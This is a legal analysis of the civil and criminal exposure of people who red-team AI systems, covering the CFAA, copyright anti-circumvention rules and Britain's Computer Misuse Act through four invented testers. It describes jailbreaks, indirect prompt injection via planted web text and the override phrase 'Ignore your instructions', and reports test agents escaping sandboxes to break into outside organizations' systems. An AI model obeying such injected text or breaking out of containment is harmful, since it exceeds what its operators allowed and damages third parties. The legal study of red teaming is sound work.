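# Legal Exposure of People Who Deliberately Elicit Prohibited AI Output

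## Who tests AI systems for prohibited output, and which laws reach them

Red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an adversary and trying to make it fail or produce prohibited output. AI companies, governments, universities, contractors and hobbyists all do it. It carries legal risk, often regardless of the tester's motive, because a tester who succeeds has obtained output that a company or a law prohibits. She may have broken her contract with the company that runs the system. Depending on how she got the output, what it contains and who saw it, she may also have broken a computer misuse statute, a law against certain content or an export control.

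The term "red team" comes from computer security, where it means a team that has permission to attack. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, use it more loosely, for outsiders who probe a released system with or without explicit consent. A 2023 White House order, since rescinded, stayed closer to the older meaning, defining the practice as structured testing for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI" (quoted in Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), the boundaries of the practice are still fuzzy. The looser usage obscures whether anyone gave permission, and much of the law depends on that.

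### Why someone has to try

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that inspect inputs and outputs. A model that refuses a plainly worded request may still comply when the request is worded differently. Testing the safeguards therefore requires looking for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The prohibited output is the evidence that the safeguards failed. For example, Ahmad and colleagues recount that outside testers found a category of prompts that got past the defenses against sexually explicit images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and that the company strengthened those defenses before release.

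In December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request) in every system they tested. But the expert time they needed to find one for biological misuse grew about fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

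Developers also differ greatly in how well their models resist attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes running the same attacks on four leading models to estimate what a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they put the likely cost above $14,000. These figures assume an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled attacker might spend less. No one could have learned of the gap from the developers' own accounts, which usually compare a new model with the company's previous one.

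The people who test AI systems for prohibited output range from public contestants to company employees. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a public competition with $300,000 in prizes, paid for by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and a community of about 15,000 people around it. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements. The best performer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in law.

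Unlike contestants, many independent researchers test AI systems without an invitation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection.

### Three senses of "prohibited"

Testers who report "violations" do not always say what the output violates. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, while every leading closed model stayed under 16%. The paper advises testers to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation. Testers set the standard in such a test themselves, so output that violates it does not necessarily break any law.

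Company policy may prohibit certain output. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, bars users from having "erotic chats" with its models. Such chats about fictional adults are generally lawful in the United States, and another company could allow them. The ban binds users because they accept terms of service that make the policy part of their contract.

Civil law, which lets an injured party sue, may prohibit output such as a picture that copies a protected work closely enough to infringe its copyright. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist whose tests of the image generator Midjourney exposed a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account, and it threatens in its terms to recover its losses from users who knowingly infringe.

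Criminal law may also prohibit output. The clearest example is sexual images of children, which many countries ban even when they are computer-generated.

One image can fall under all three prohibitions, since Anthropic also forbids infringement and child sexual abuse material. But this overlap is small compared with what only company policy forbids. Usage policies generally reach "beyond what is already illegal", as Longpre and colleagues put it. Anthropic's list includes conspiratorial narratives, content that promotes eating disorders, glorified gore and needless cruelty towards its models. A tester in the United States who obtains a sample of any of these and keeps it in a log has usually produced nothing unlawful. Most jailbreak results violate only company policy. That judgment comes from comparing the policies with the law, not from a count of jailbreaks, and it is weaker for image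 generators, for technical answers about weapons, and in countries that punish more kinds of speech.

It also concerns only the output, while some rules govern how a tester obtains that output, regardless of what it contains. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorization, so a tester who jailbreaks a model without permission can breach the contract even if the output is harmless. Computer misuse statutes likewise concern access to a computer.

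### Civil liability, criminal liability and account bans

In a civil case, a company or private person sues, and the court may order the loser to pay damages or stop the conduct. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and the penalty may be a fine or prison. Some statutes allow both, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. A hacking accusation can also arise in a civil case about something else. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to dismiss the case partly by alleging that the newspaper's probing of the model amounted to hacking.

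An AI company can waive its own right to sue a tester, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Longpre and colleagues warn that just querying a model for certain content can be a crime in some jurisdictions, "whether for red teaming or not". Researchers may underestimate this criminal risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes a popular belief that research on software and platforms carries only civil risks now that the two statutes above apply to less of it. The paper objects that fraud law has received little attention, even though researchers increasingly need clever and possibly deceptive methods to learn how opaque AI systems work.

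Testers most often face account closure, which a provider can impose without going to court. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure covers violations of every kind and doesn't separate out testers. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research.

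### Mental state and motive

A crime normally consists of a forbidden act and a state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) ranks four such states, all of which can arise in red teaming. A tester who wants a model to produce a forbidden image acts purposely. She acts knowingly if she runs a thousand prompts for another reason but is practically certain that a few will produce such an image. She acts recklessly if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of that result but goes ahead, and negligently if the risk never occurs to her but would have occurred to a reasonable person. A small class of strict liability offenses requires no guilty state of mind.

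Federal criminal law has no uniform definitions of mental states, so their meaning depends on the statute. When a statute doesn't specify one, courts usually presume that the prosecution must prove the defendant at least knew the facts that make the conduct wrongful (Foster, *Mens Rea*, 2021). Claims for breach of contract usually require no guilty mind.

Motive is the reason behind the intention, and it normally does not affect criminal liability. In *United States of America v. Safehouse* (2021), the Third Circuit considered a plan by Safehouse, a Philadelphia nonprofit, to open a room where visitors would inject their own illegal drugs while staff stood by to reverse overdoses. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and intentionally make a place available for drug use. The trial court sided with Safehouse, reasoning that its purpose was to offer medical care and save lives. The appeals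 court reversed, holding that only the visitors needed the purpose of using drugs, and added that Safehouse itself had that purpose. The judges called the group's motives admirable but wrote that its "benevolent motive makes no difference". Safehouse also did not have to know that the drug use was illegal.

A red teamer would face the same difficulty. Her mental state is the intent to obtain the forbidden output, and her motive is to help someone fix the safeguard. The case was about drugs, but Foster treats the distinction between mental state and motive as common in modern criminal law. He also notes exceptions. Motive is an element of hate crimes, and it can matter to defenses such as necessity or duress. Some statutes use the word "willfully", which can require proof that the defendant knew her conduct was unlawful. Beyond such cases, the Third Circuit told Safehouse's supporters to ask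 Congress for an exception.

### What can protect a tester

People in the field use "safe harbor" to mean any rule or promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to liability or reprisal. These rules and promises vary widely in how much protection they give.

| Device | Who grants it | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory defense | The legislature | A court acquits an accused person who meets its terms | The accused usually has to prove it, after being charged |
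| Charging policy | Prosecutors | They decline the cases it describes | They can withdraw it, and private parties can still sue |
| Contractual promise | The company that owns the system | The company gives up its own claims | It does not bind prosecutors or third parties |
| Immunity | Usually the legislature | It bars the claim or prosecution altogether | It covers only the people and acts it names |

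The best-known charging policy is *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, the chapter on that statute in the Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors. Since 2022 it has directed them to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended to do good-faith security research and did it. It ends with a disclaimer that it guides government lawyers and creates no right that a defendant could enforce in court.

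In January 2026, the security company HackerOne launched a framework that offers testers a contractual promise. Organizations that adopt it authorize researchers to test their AI systems in good faith, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The safe harbor that more than 350 researchers and advocates called for in 2024 would also have relied on promises by companies. Such a promise can also protect testers under criminal law if the offense consists of using a computer without authorization, because the owner's authorization removes an element of the crime. It does not protect a tester whose offense lies in the content she obtained.

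Immunity is rarer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* mentions safe harbors for security research under section 1201 and a broad liability shield for organizations that share information for cybersecurity purposes. It says good-faith AI research still has no clear equivalent.

### Four testers

Four invented testers raise most of the legal questions between them. All of them work in the United States, and none intends any harm.

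Tester A is an independent researcher with an ordinary account on a chatbot hosted on the provider's servers. When he signed up, he accepted terms of service that forbid jailbreaking without permission, which he has not requested. The chatbot refuses to write a false but persuasive article about a vaccine. He rewords the request over several messages until it complies. He uses only the chat window and sees no other user's data. He plans to report the weakness to the provider and then publish his findings.

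Tester B is a crowdworker paid per task. His contract is with a vendor that supplies testers to the developer of an image model, and he has no agreement with the developer. His instructions are to find out whether the model will produce sexual content despite its filters. He writes prompts that ask for adults, but he cannot control how old the figures look. He looks at the pictures and rates them, and the vendor's software stores a copy of each.

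Tester C, an academic, downloaded an open-weight model under its developer's license and runs it on her own machine. Researchers often choose such models because they have no account that a provider could terminate. She gets the model past its refusals and saves every output on her own drive, which nobody else can access.

Tester D is a team at an American university that asks several hosted models for help with chemical and biological weapons, to see whether they give answers that would work. The providers have not invited the team, and their policies do not allow outsiders to jailbreak models for this purpose. Two members are foreign nationals on U.S. visas. A specialist on the team marks which answers are technically correct, and every member can read the transcripts and the marks.

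## When prompting counts as hacking under United States law

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984. It covered only national security information, financial information and government computers, according to Berris's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023). Congress later widened the act, which now prohibits seven kinds of conduct. Two of them could apply to someone who jailbreaks a hosted model: obtaining information through unauthorized access, under section 1030(a)(2)(C), and damaging a computer, under section 1030(a)(5).

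A person violates the information provision if she intentionally accesses a "protected" computer, either "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information by doing so. Most of this is easy to prove against a tester, and nearly all the dispute is about authorization. Courts treat effectively every computer with an internet connection as protected, according to Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, so a provider's servers qualify. Seeing data on a screen is probably enough to obtain it. A person acts intentionally if the access was her conscious objective, even if she meant no harm, so a wish to help the provider does not excuse a tester who had no permission to be on its system.

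Tester C faces little legal risk under either provision. She runs an open-weight model on her own machine, so she needs no one else's authorization. That would change if she gave the model tools and an internet connection and it accessed someone else's computer without permission.

### Van Buren and the gates

Until 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about people who have permission to use a system but break its rules. Four circuits held that a user exceeded her authorized access if she used the system for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching an agreement or policy. Three others read the law more narrowly and required her to get past a technical barrier. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, analyzed eight kinds of attack on machine learning systems under both readings. Under the narrow reading, an attacker who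 only sent queries and studied the answers did not exceed her access, even if she used the answers to copy the model or infer private training data. Under the broad reading, the result often depended on how a court interpreted the provider's terms of service.

The Supreme Court read "exceeds authorized access" narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a police database using his valid login. The Court reversed his conviction because he was allowed to access the database, even though his purpose was improper. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down inquiry", a person either can or cannot access a computer system, and either can or cannot access certain areas within it. Someone exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from areas of the computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to him.

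*Van Buren* helps tester A. The provider's ban on jailbreaking restricts how he uses a chat window he is allowed to use, and under that decision, breaking a restriction on use is not hacking. But in a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can limit access, or whether contracts and policies can too. A provider could still argue that its terms prohibit access to certain output and don't just restrict how people use the service.

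In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the gates test to a company that had copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The judges likened hacking to breaking and entering, and reasoned that a page open to everyone has no gate to lift or lower. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that anyone can use without signing in. Tester A had to open an account, so his chatbot has a gate, but he is protected because the provider let him through it.

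A year before *Van Buren*, a federal trial court reached a similar conclusion in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Siva Kumar and colleagues note that the court found a planned academic study of consumer websites would not be a crime under the CFAA, even though it would breach the sites' terms.

### Whether a refusal is a gate

A prompt to a hosted chatbot passes through several layers. A filter checks it for forbidden requests. The application then combines it with a system prompt, which is a set of plain-English instructions that tell the model how to behave and that the user normally cannot see. The model generates an answer, which another filter checks. A jailbreak gets a request past all of these layers. The Supreme Court took its examples of "areas" from personal computers, and lawyers disagree about which of a chatbot's layers, if any, counts as a separate area.

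Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that jailbreaking can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He makes this case in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) and in a longer article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025). Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar think a court could agree with him but might well not. Both sides use the term "prompt injection" broadly enough to include jailbreaks.

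| Question | Kilovaty | Albert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Is a content restriction a gate? | Yes, because it is code that separates permitted from forbidden content | Unclear, because "off limits" might mean a login or might mean only a filter |
| What does a jailbreaking user reach? | Parts of the AI that its developers did not authorize him to reach | Possibly nothing new, since he never leaves the prompt |
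| What is the closest comparison? | An attack on a database | Tricking someone behind a closed door into telling a secret |
| Has an account holder broken the law? | Yes, though prosecutors should pursue only dangerous cases | Plausibly, but not certainly |

Kilovaty's premise is that content restrictions are code and that the gates test concerns getting around code. Filters are code, and a provider could fairly call them barriers. But a model also refuses because of its training, which adjusts the same parameters that produce all its other answers, so the forbidden answers are not kept separately. Kilovaty himself raises another difficulty, drawing on Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime. Kerr would punish bypassing code only where the code is a "real barrier" rather than a "speed bump". That test would be awkward for AI models. FAR.AI's cost estimates suggest that their resistance to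 jailbreaks varies widely, so the same attempt might be lawful on a weakly guarded model and criminal on a well-guarded one.

Kilovaty compares prompting to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field to make the database reveal, change or delete records. Kerr calls such attacks "unauthorized and illegal", and Kilovaty would treat prompts the same way because they too make a system do something its code normally prevents. The comparison is strong for a prompt that extracts something the provider has stored and hidden, such as the system prompt or personal data that the model memorized in training. It is much weaker for tester A, because the vaccine article did not exist until the model wrote it.

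Kilovaty replies that it makes little difference whether the information was stored or the model generated it. He may be right that the user has "obtained information" either way, but that is only one element of the offense. Under *Van Buren*, an account holder exceeds his access by obtaining information located in a forbidden area, and it is hard to say where a text was located before the model generated it.

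Kilovaty's argument is easier to make on intent. He gives the example of researchers who added a string of letters and symbols to a request the model had refused, after which the model drafted a post encouraging drunk driving. Nobody types such a string by accident, and red teamers also tend to record what they were trying to do.

Albert and colleagues trace the uncertainty to the wording of *Van Buren*. One passage describes a user "entering" an area to which her authorization does not extend. On that reading, a jailbreaker resembles a thief who tricks someone inside a house into telling him a secret but never goes in himself. Another passage refers only to obtaining information in areas that are off limits, and does not suggest that the user has to enter them. Under that wording, getting past a simple safety filter exceeds authorized access if such a filter can put information off limits.

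They have much less doubt about a tester who has no right to use the system at all, such as one who bypasses a login. She would almost surely be liable for retrieving any information.

Tester A has the stronger argument because he used an account the provider gave him, stayed in the chat window, and obtained text that nobody had stored. A court could still rule against him. The provider's case would be far stronger if he had extracted another customer's records through the same window.

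### Closed accounts and the Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling

Tester A's legal position gets worse if the provider bans him. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have shared their passwords with that third party. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized. A banned tester who opens a new account under another name could face the same claim, and the argument about "areas" would not help him because he would have no permission to use the system at all. An automatic suspension is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, so he could dispute whether it revoked his permission permanently.

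Albert and colleagues found little case law on claims based on an English-language prompt. On August 3, 2026, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish wrote in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models. The next day, the Ninth Circuit decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, software that carries out tasks for a user.

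Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. After Amazon objected, a trial court barred the assistant from the site in March 2026, reasoning that customers' permission could not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that accessing a computer means entering the system itself, and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns access by a person, not a software tool. The assistant sent screenshots from the customer's machine to Perplexity, which sent back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

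Under the ruling, a red teamer who sets an automated agent to attack a chatbot is probably the person who accesses it, and cannot blame the agent. The court also equated access with entry, which gives some support to the thief-outside-the-door reading. The support is limited because the judges were deciding who had entered Amazon's system, and had no reason to ask whether a user already inside can enter another area by typing. The law firm ZwillGen notes that they also left open whether Perplexity lacked authorization and whether Amazon had shown enough loss to sue. Because the decision concerned a preliminary injunction, the judges were predicting who would probably win, and different facts could lead to a different result.

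Civil cases like Amazon's also matter for criminal law because courts have to read the Act the same way in both settings, a rule that the Ninth Circuit repeated in *hiQ*, as Berris points out. If an AI company persuaded an appeals court that jailbreaking exceeds authorized access, the ruling would also support prosecutions that the company might not have wanted.

### Damage, loss and the $5,000 threshold

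Section 1030(a)(5)(A) applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. It applies whether or not the person had an account. A prompt seems to fit the quoted list. One court has defined the list as covering anything that can be sent to a computer to make it do something, though another doubted that Congress meant to include all typing on a keyboard.

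Damage is the harder element for a prosecutor to prove. The Act defines it as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The Sixth Circuit found damage in *Pulte Homes*, where a union's campaign of calls and emails hampered a company's ability to use its phones and mail. Courts have generally not found damage where someone only copied or disclosed confidential information. Albert and colleagues conclude that a prompt that only retrieves information is unlikely to violate this provision, even if it reveals private training data.

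A prompt that knocks a service offline would be different, and so would one that corrupts a model's memory and changes the answers other people receive. Prompts that only repurpose a model are harder to classify. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that forcing a model to perform a task its creator never intended would itself impair the system and count as damage. An ordinary jailbreak could fit that description. In 2024, Siva Kumar, Penney and Albert were more cautious and suggested that repurposing could count if it also affected other users. The later view fits the statutory definition better. Tester A's conversation leaves the model as available and accurate for everyone else as it was before.

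Two companion provisions require less than intentional damage. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage, and section 1030(a)(5)(C) covers damage and loss without requiring recklessness. Both apply only to people who access a computer without authorization, not to those who exceed their authorization. In *Pulte Homes* the court dismissed the claims under these provisions because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked permission to contact it. Kilovaty described jailbreaking as access without authorization in his 2024 essay, but as access in excess of authorization in his later article. Only the first description would expose an account holder to liability for careless damage.

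To sue, a company must usually also show at least $5,000 of loss within one year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. An AI company could easily spend that much on engineers who trace a jailbreak and strengthen a filter. Albert and colleagues accept that if a tester extracts private data without authorization, the cost of added security measures might count. But they also note that *Van Buren* tied loss to the kind of technological harm that hacking naturally causes. Tester A could argue that his prompts broke nothing and that the provider spent the money to improve a weak product.

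The $5,000 loss threshold does not protect Tester A from prosecution, because a basic violation of the information provision requires no loss. The offense can become a felony if the value of the information obtained, as distinct from the loss, exceeds $5,000. Kilovaty admits that nobody knows how to put a dollar value on a model's forbidden answers, and suggests that it might be better to judge them by how dangerous they are. Tester A could ask prosecutors to apply the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, but that policy covers security research, and testing a chatbot for vaccine misinformation may not qualify.

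### Instructions planted in what a model reads

In an indirect prompt injection, the tester hides an instruction in a web page, email or document and waits for a model to read it. The person who then accesses a computer may be a stranger who asked an AI assistant to summarize the page. Albert and colleagues consider liability less likely in this case because the stranger did not mean to exceed authorized access and the tester did not directly access the stranger's system. Prosecutors could argue that the stranger was only the tester's tool, but Albert and colleagues call that theory novel and discuss it mainly for people who plant text in data they know a developer will use to train a model.

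Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a 2026 policy article by an undergraduate, describes the result as a gap in the law. The attacker writes instructions on his own page, the assistant has permission to read that page, and the assistant uses only access that its user was entitled to. Khanna proposes that Congress extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases in which someone compels an authorized system to act outside its user's aims. That amendment would cover thieves who redirect payments, but it could also cover researchers unless it included an exception for them.

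*Amazon v. Perplexity* may widen the gap, since the judges treated the person using an assistant as the one who accesses a website. The ruling would not help a tester whose planted text deletes a stranger's files, because the deletion counts as damage under the statute and he meant the text to run. In a case about browser cookies, a court found that a company had knowingly caused a transmission by placing a file on users' computers, and a prosecutor could compare planting an instruction to placing that file. A tester avoids most of these questions if she plants the text on her own page, sends only her own assistant to read it, and gives that assistant access only to her own data.

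### Free speech and state law

Because prompts are usually written in English and the First Amendment protects speech, Albert and colleagues think a court might read the CFAA narrowly, especially the damage provision, which broadly covers any "program, information, code, or command". They cite a 2008 dispute in which Boston's transit authority tried to use that provision against MIT students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway free. At a hearing, the judge doubted that giving a talk was the kind of "transmission" Congress had in mind. The parties settled, so he never wrote an opinion on the point.

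A provider would answer that a prompt is more like computer code than a talk. Courts protect code as speech but allow more regulation of what it does, and the Second Circuit has denied protection to instructions that people are meant to follow without thinking. A jailbreak prompt is addressed to a machine and intended to produce a particular effect, and the more reliably it works, the more it looks like a command. Albert and colleagues still doubt that a damage claim based on a sentence such as "Ignore your instructions" would survive constitutional review, but they acknowledge that constitutional challenges to the CFAA have not been very successful, so Tester A would do better to rely on *Van Buren* first.

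States have their own computer crime laws. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act is the most relevant because many AI companies are based there. Albert and colleagues describe it as very similar to the federal act. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit noted that the California act defines "access" more broadly but that liability still depends on who accessed the computer or caused the access, and Amazon's claim under it was likely to fail for the same reason as its federal claim. The wording about causing access could matter when a tester plants instructions that cause a stranger's assistant to act. Other states' laws may differ, and a federal court's reading of the CFAA does not bind a state court interpreting its own state's statute.

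### Section 1201 and the locks on copyrighted works

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing digital locks, such as the encryption on a film or a lock on a program. The ban applies no matter who owns the computer, so tester C cannot rely on owning hers the way she can under the CFAA.

The statute contains a permanent exception for security testing, but it requires authorization from the computer's owner or operator. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress also adopts broader temporary exemptions, based on recommendations from the Register of Copyrights. One allows people to circumvent locks on computer programs for good-faith security research. Others permit "jailbreaking" of phones, televisions and routers, but there the word refers to removing restrictions on which software a device will run, not to prompting an AI model.

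In the 2024 round, AI researchers asked for an exemption for what the petition called "trustworthiness" research, and the Librarian refused, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The refusal was partly good news for them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that the Copyright Office thought an exemption unnecessary for three common techniques, because none of them circumvents an access control in the first place:

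- using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around limits on how many requests a user may send in a given time

That account comes from members of the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked the Office for this clarification. They add that it is not an exemption. Tester A could cite the Office's view if a provider threatened him under section 1201, but a court would reach its own conclusion. The view also does not apply to the CFAA. Opening a new account after a ban may be unauthorized access under *Power Ventures* even if it circumvents no copyright protections.

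The finding weakens Kilovaty's argument a little, because the Office did not regard the guardrails he calls a technological gate as a control on access. But it was interpreting a statute about access to copyrighted works, so a court could accept its view and still find that the guardrails close off part of a computer under the CFAA.

Some AI research still carries legal risk. A tester who breaks encryption or rights-management software to inspect a model needs an exemption, and the one for security research may not cover her if she is looking for discrimination, inaccuracy or copyright infringement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observes that researchers study many such flaws, which are not necessarily security flaws. Tester C does not have this problem. She did not break any protection to get the model, because its developer lets anyone download the weights, and prompting it past its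 refusals gives her no access to a work that she did not already have.

Petitions for the next round were due on August 24, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On October 28 the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and will go through the full process again. The security research exemption is on the Office's list, *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it will probably continue until October 2030. The Office also sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Its overview gives the subject of only one, the repair of computer programs, and does not show whether any of the others concerns AI research. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, and opponents'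 comments are due on February 22, 2027.

### When a model under test breaks into someone else's system

Testers A and C use models that only answer them. Companies also test agents that can act on a network, and in July 2026 some of these escaped their test environments. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with their safeguards reduced, in a closed environment whose only outside link ran through a third party's software. On July 9, according to Cohen and colleagues, the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organizations. It blamed a configuration error that had left test environments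 online, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies on criminal exposure, see a plausible case against a company in OpenAI's position under the reckless damage provision, because it knew what the models could do, deliberately lowered their safeguards, and left a connection open. They point to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. They also cite a case in which a court allowed a CFAA claim to proceed after Porsche sent cars a remote software update that caused unintended damage.

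This theory is weakest on access, because Section 1030(a)(5)(B) requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris wrote his program to spread to other people's machines, and Porsche meant to reach the cars, but OpenAI apparently meant to keep its models inside the test environment. If intent requires a conscious objective, then carelessness about whether a model will escape is not an intention to access Hugging Face's computers. A prosecutor might respond that OpenAI had told the models to break into computers and should not escape liability just because the models broke into a different one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

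It may be easier to establish who accessed the computer. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a customer stood between the company and the website, and the Ninth Circuit left open the possibility of holding a developer responsible if it controls an agent more closely or its own servers contact the target. A developer that runs its own model in its own test has no such customer. The Anthropic incidents look harder to prosecute as reckless, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk and the company says the connection was a mistake.

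Hugging Face could also sue without waiting for a prosecutor. The cost of investigating an intrusion on that scale would probably exceed the Act's $5,000 loss threshold. But the right to sue depends on a violation of the Act, so Hugging Face would face the same difficulty in establishing that the access was intentional.

The same rules apply to a university group or a lone researcher who gives an agent hacking tools and a network connection. If Tester C connected her model to the internet and told it to look for vulnerable machines, the rules would apply to her, and she could hardly deny that she intended access. Enforcement may also become stricter. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order does not change the definition of the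 crime.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record, before a test begins, every decision to lower a safeguard, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. This record could show that the testers took care, but it could also help the other side, because a tester who wrote down that a model might escape will find it hard to deny later that she knew of the risk.

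## Computer misuse law in Britain and elsewhere

Britain's main hacking statute, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, leaves tester A more exposed than American law does. British courts have no equivalent of the gates test in *Van Buren*, and the Act has no defense for someone who gains access for a good reason. Ministers have promised one, but it would not help him on the terms reported so far. Belgium and Portugal already protect security researchers by statute, though their legislators had software flaws in mind.

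### The British offenses

Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense if she makes a computer perform any function, intending to gain access to a program or data that she knows she is not authorized to access. She does not have to succeed, get past a security measure or cause damage. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 carries a prison sentence of up to ten years. A person commits the offense if she does something she knows is unauthorized and either intends it to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about whether it will. The impairment can be temporary. Section 3A prohibits making, supplying or obtaining an "article", which can be any program or electronic data, for use in the Act's other offenses. Someone who supplies an article is liable even if she only believes that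 another person is likely to use it for an offense.

Under section 17, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. A good motive does not make access authorized. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant. After donating to a charity appeal online, he had suspected the site was fake and tried to reach files outside its public pages to check. The judge expressed regret but fined him £400.

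The tools offense has troubled legislators too. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), the Earl of Erroll recalled that peers had accepted it unhappily because they wanted to stop hacking tools from circulating freely. He said the result was that "there is no defence against being a good guy".

### Whether a jailbreak meets section 1

American lawyers disagree about where a chatbot's answer is located before the model writes it. This matters less under the British Act, where access includes running a program as well as having data displayed. Tester A runs the provider's model every time he sends a prompt, so any dispute would be about whether he had consent.

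A defendant would argue, as he would under *Van Buren*, that the terms of service only restrict how he uses a model he is allowed to run. *DPP v Bignell* (1997) gives him some support. Two police officers had obtained car records for private reasons, and the court held that an improper purpose did not make their access unauthorized. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later accepted the result but criticized the reasoning.

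In the 1999 extradition case *ex parte Allison*, an American Express employee could open customers' accounts on her computer but looked at accounts that nobody had assigned to her. The judges held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind, so her ability to open the files did not amount to consent. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The court reasoned that the owner of a mail server impliedly consents to ordinary email but not to messages sent to disrupt the system.

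A provider could combine these cases to argue that its consent covers ordinary conversation but not jailbreaking, which its terms forbid. But Allison's accomplice read stored records and Lennon flooded a server, while tester A only rewords a request. No reported English case appears to decide whether breaching a chatbot's terms withdraws consent. A charge under section 1 is therefore arguable, though a court might well reject it.

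The prosecution would also have to prove that tester A knew he lacked consent. His acceptance of the provider's terms is evidence that he knew, but people often accept terms without reading them. A researcher who quotes the ban in her paper would find it harder to deny that she knew.

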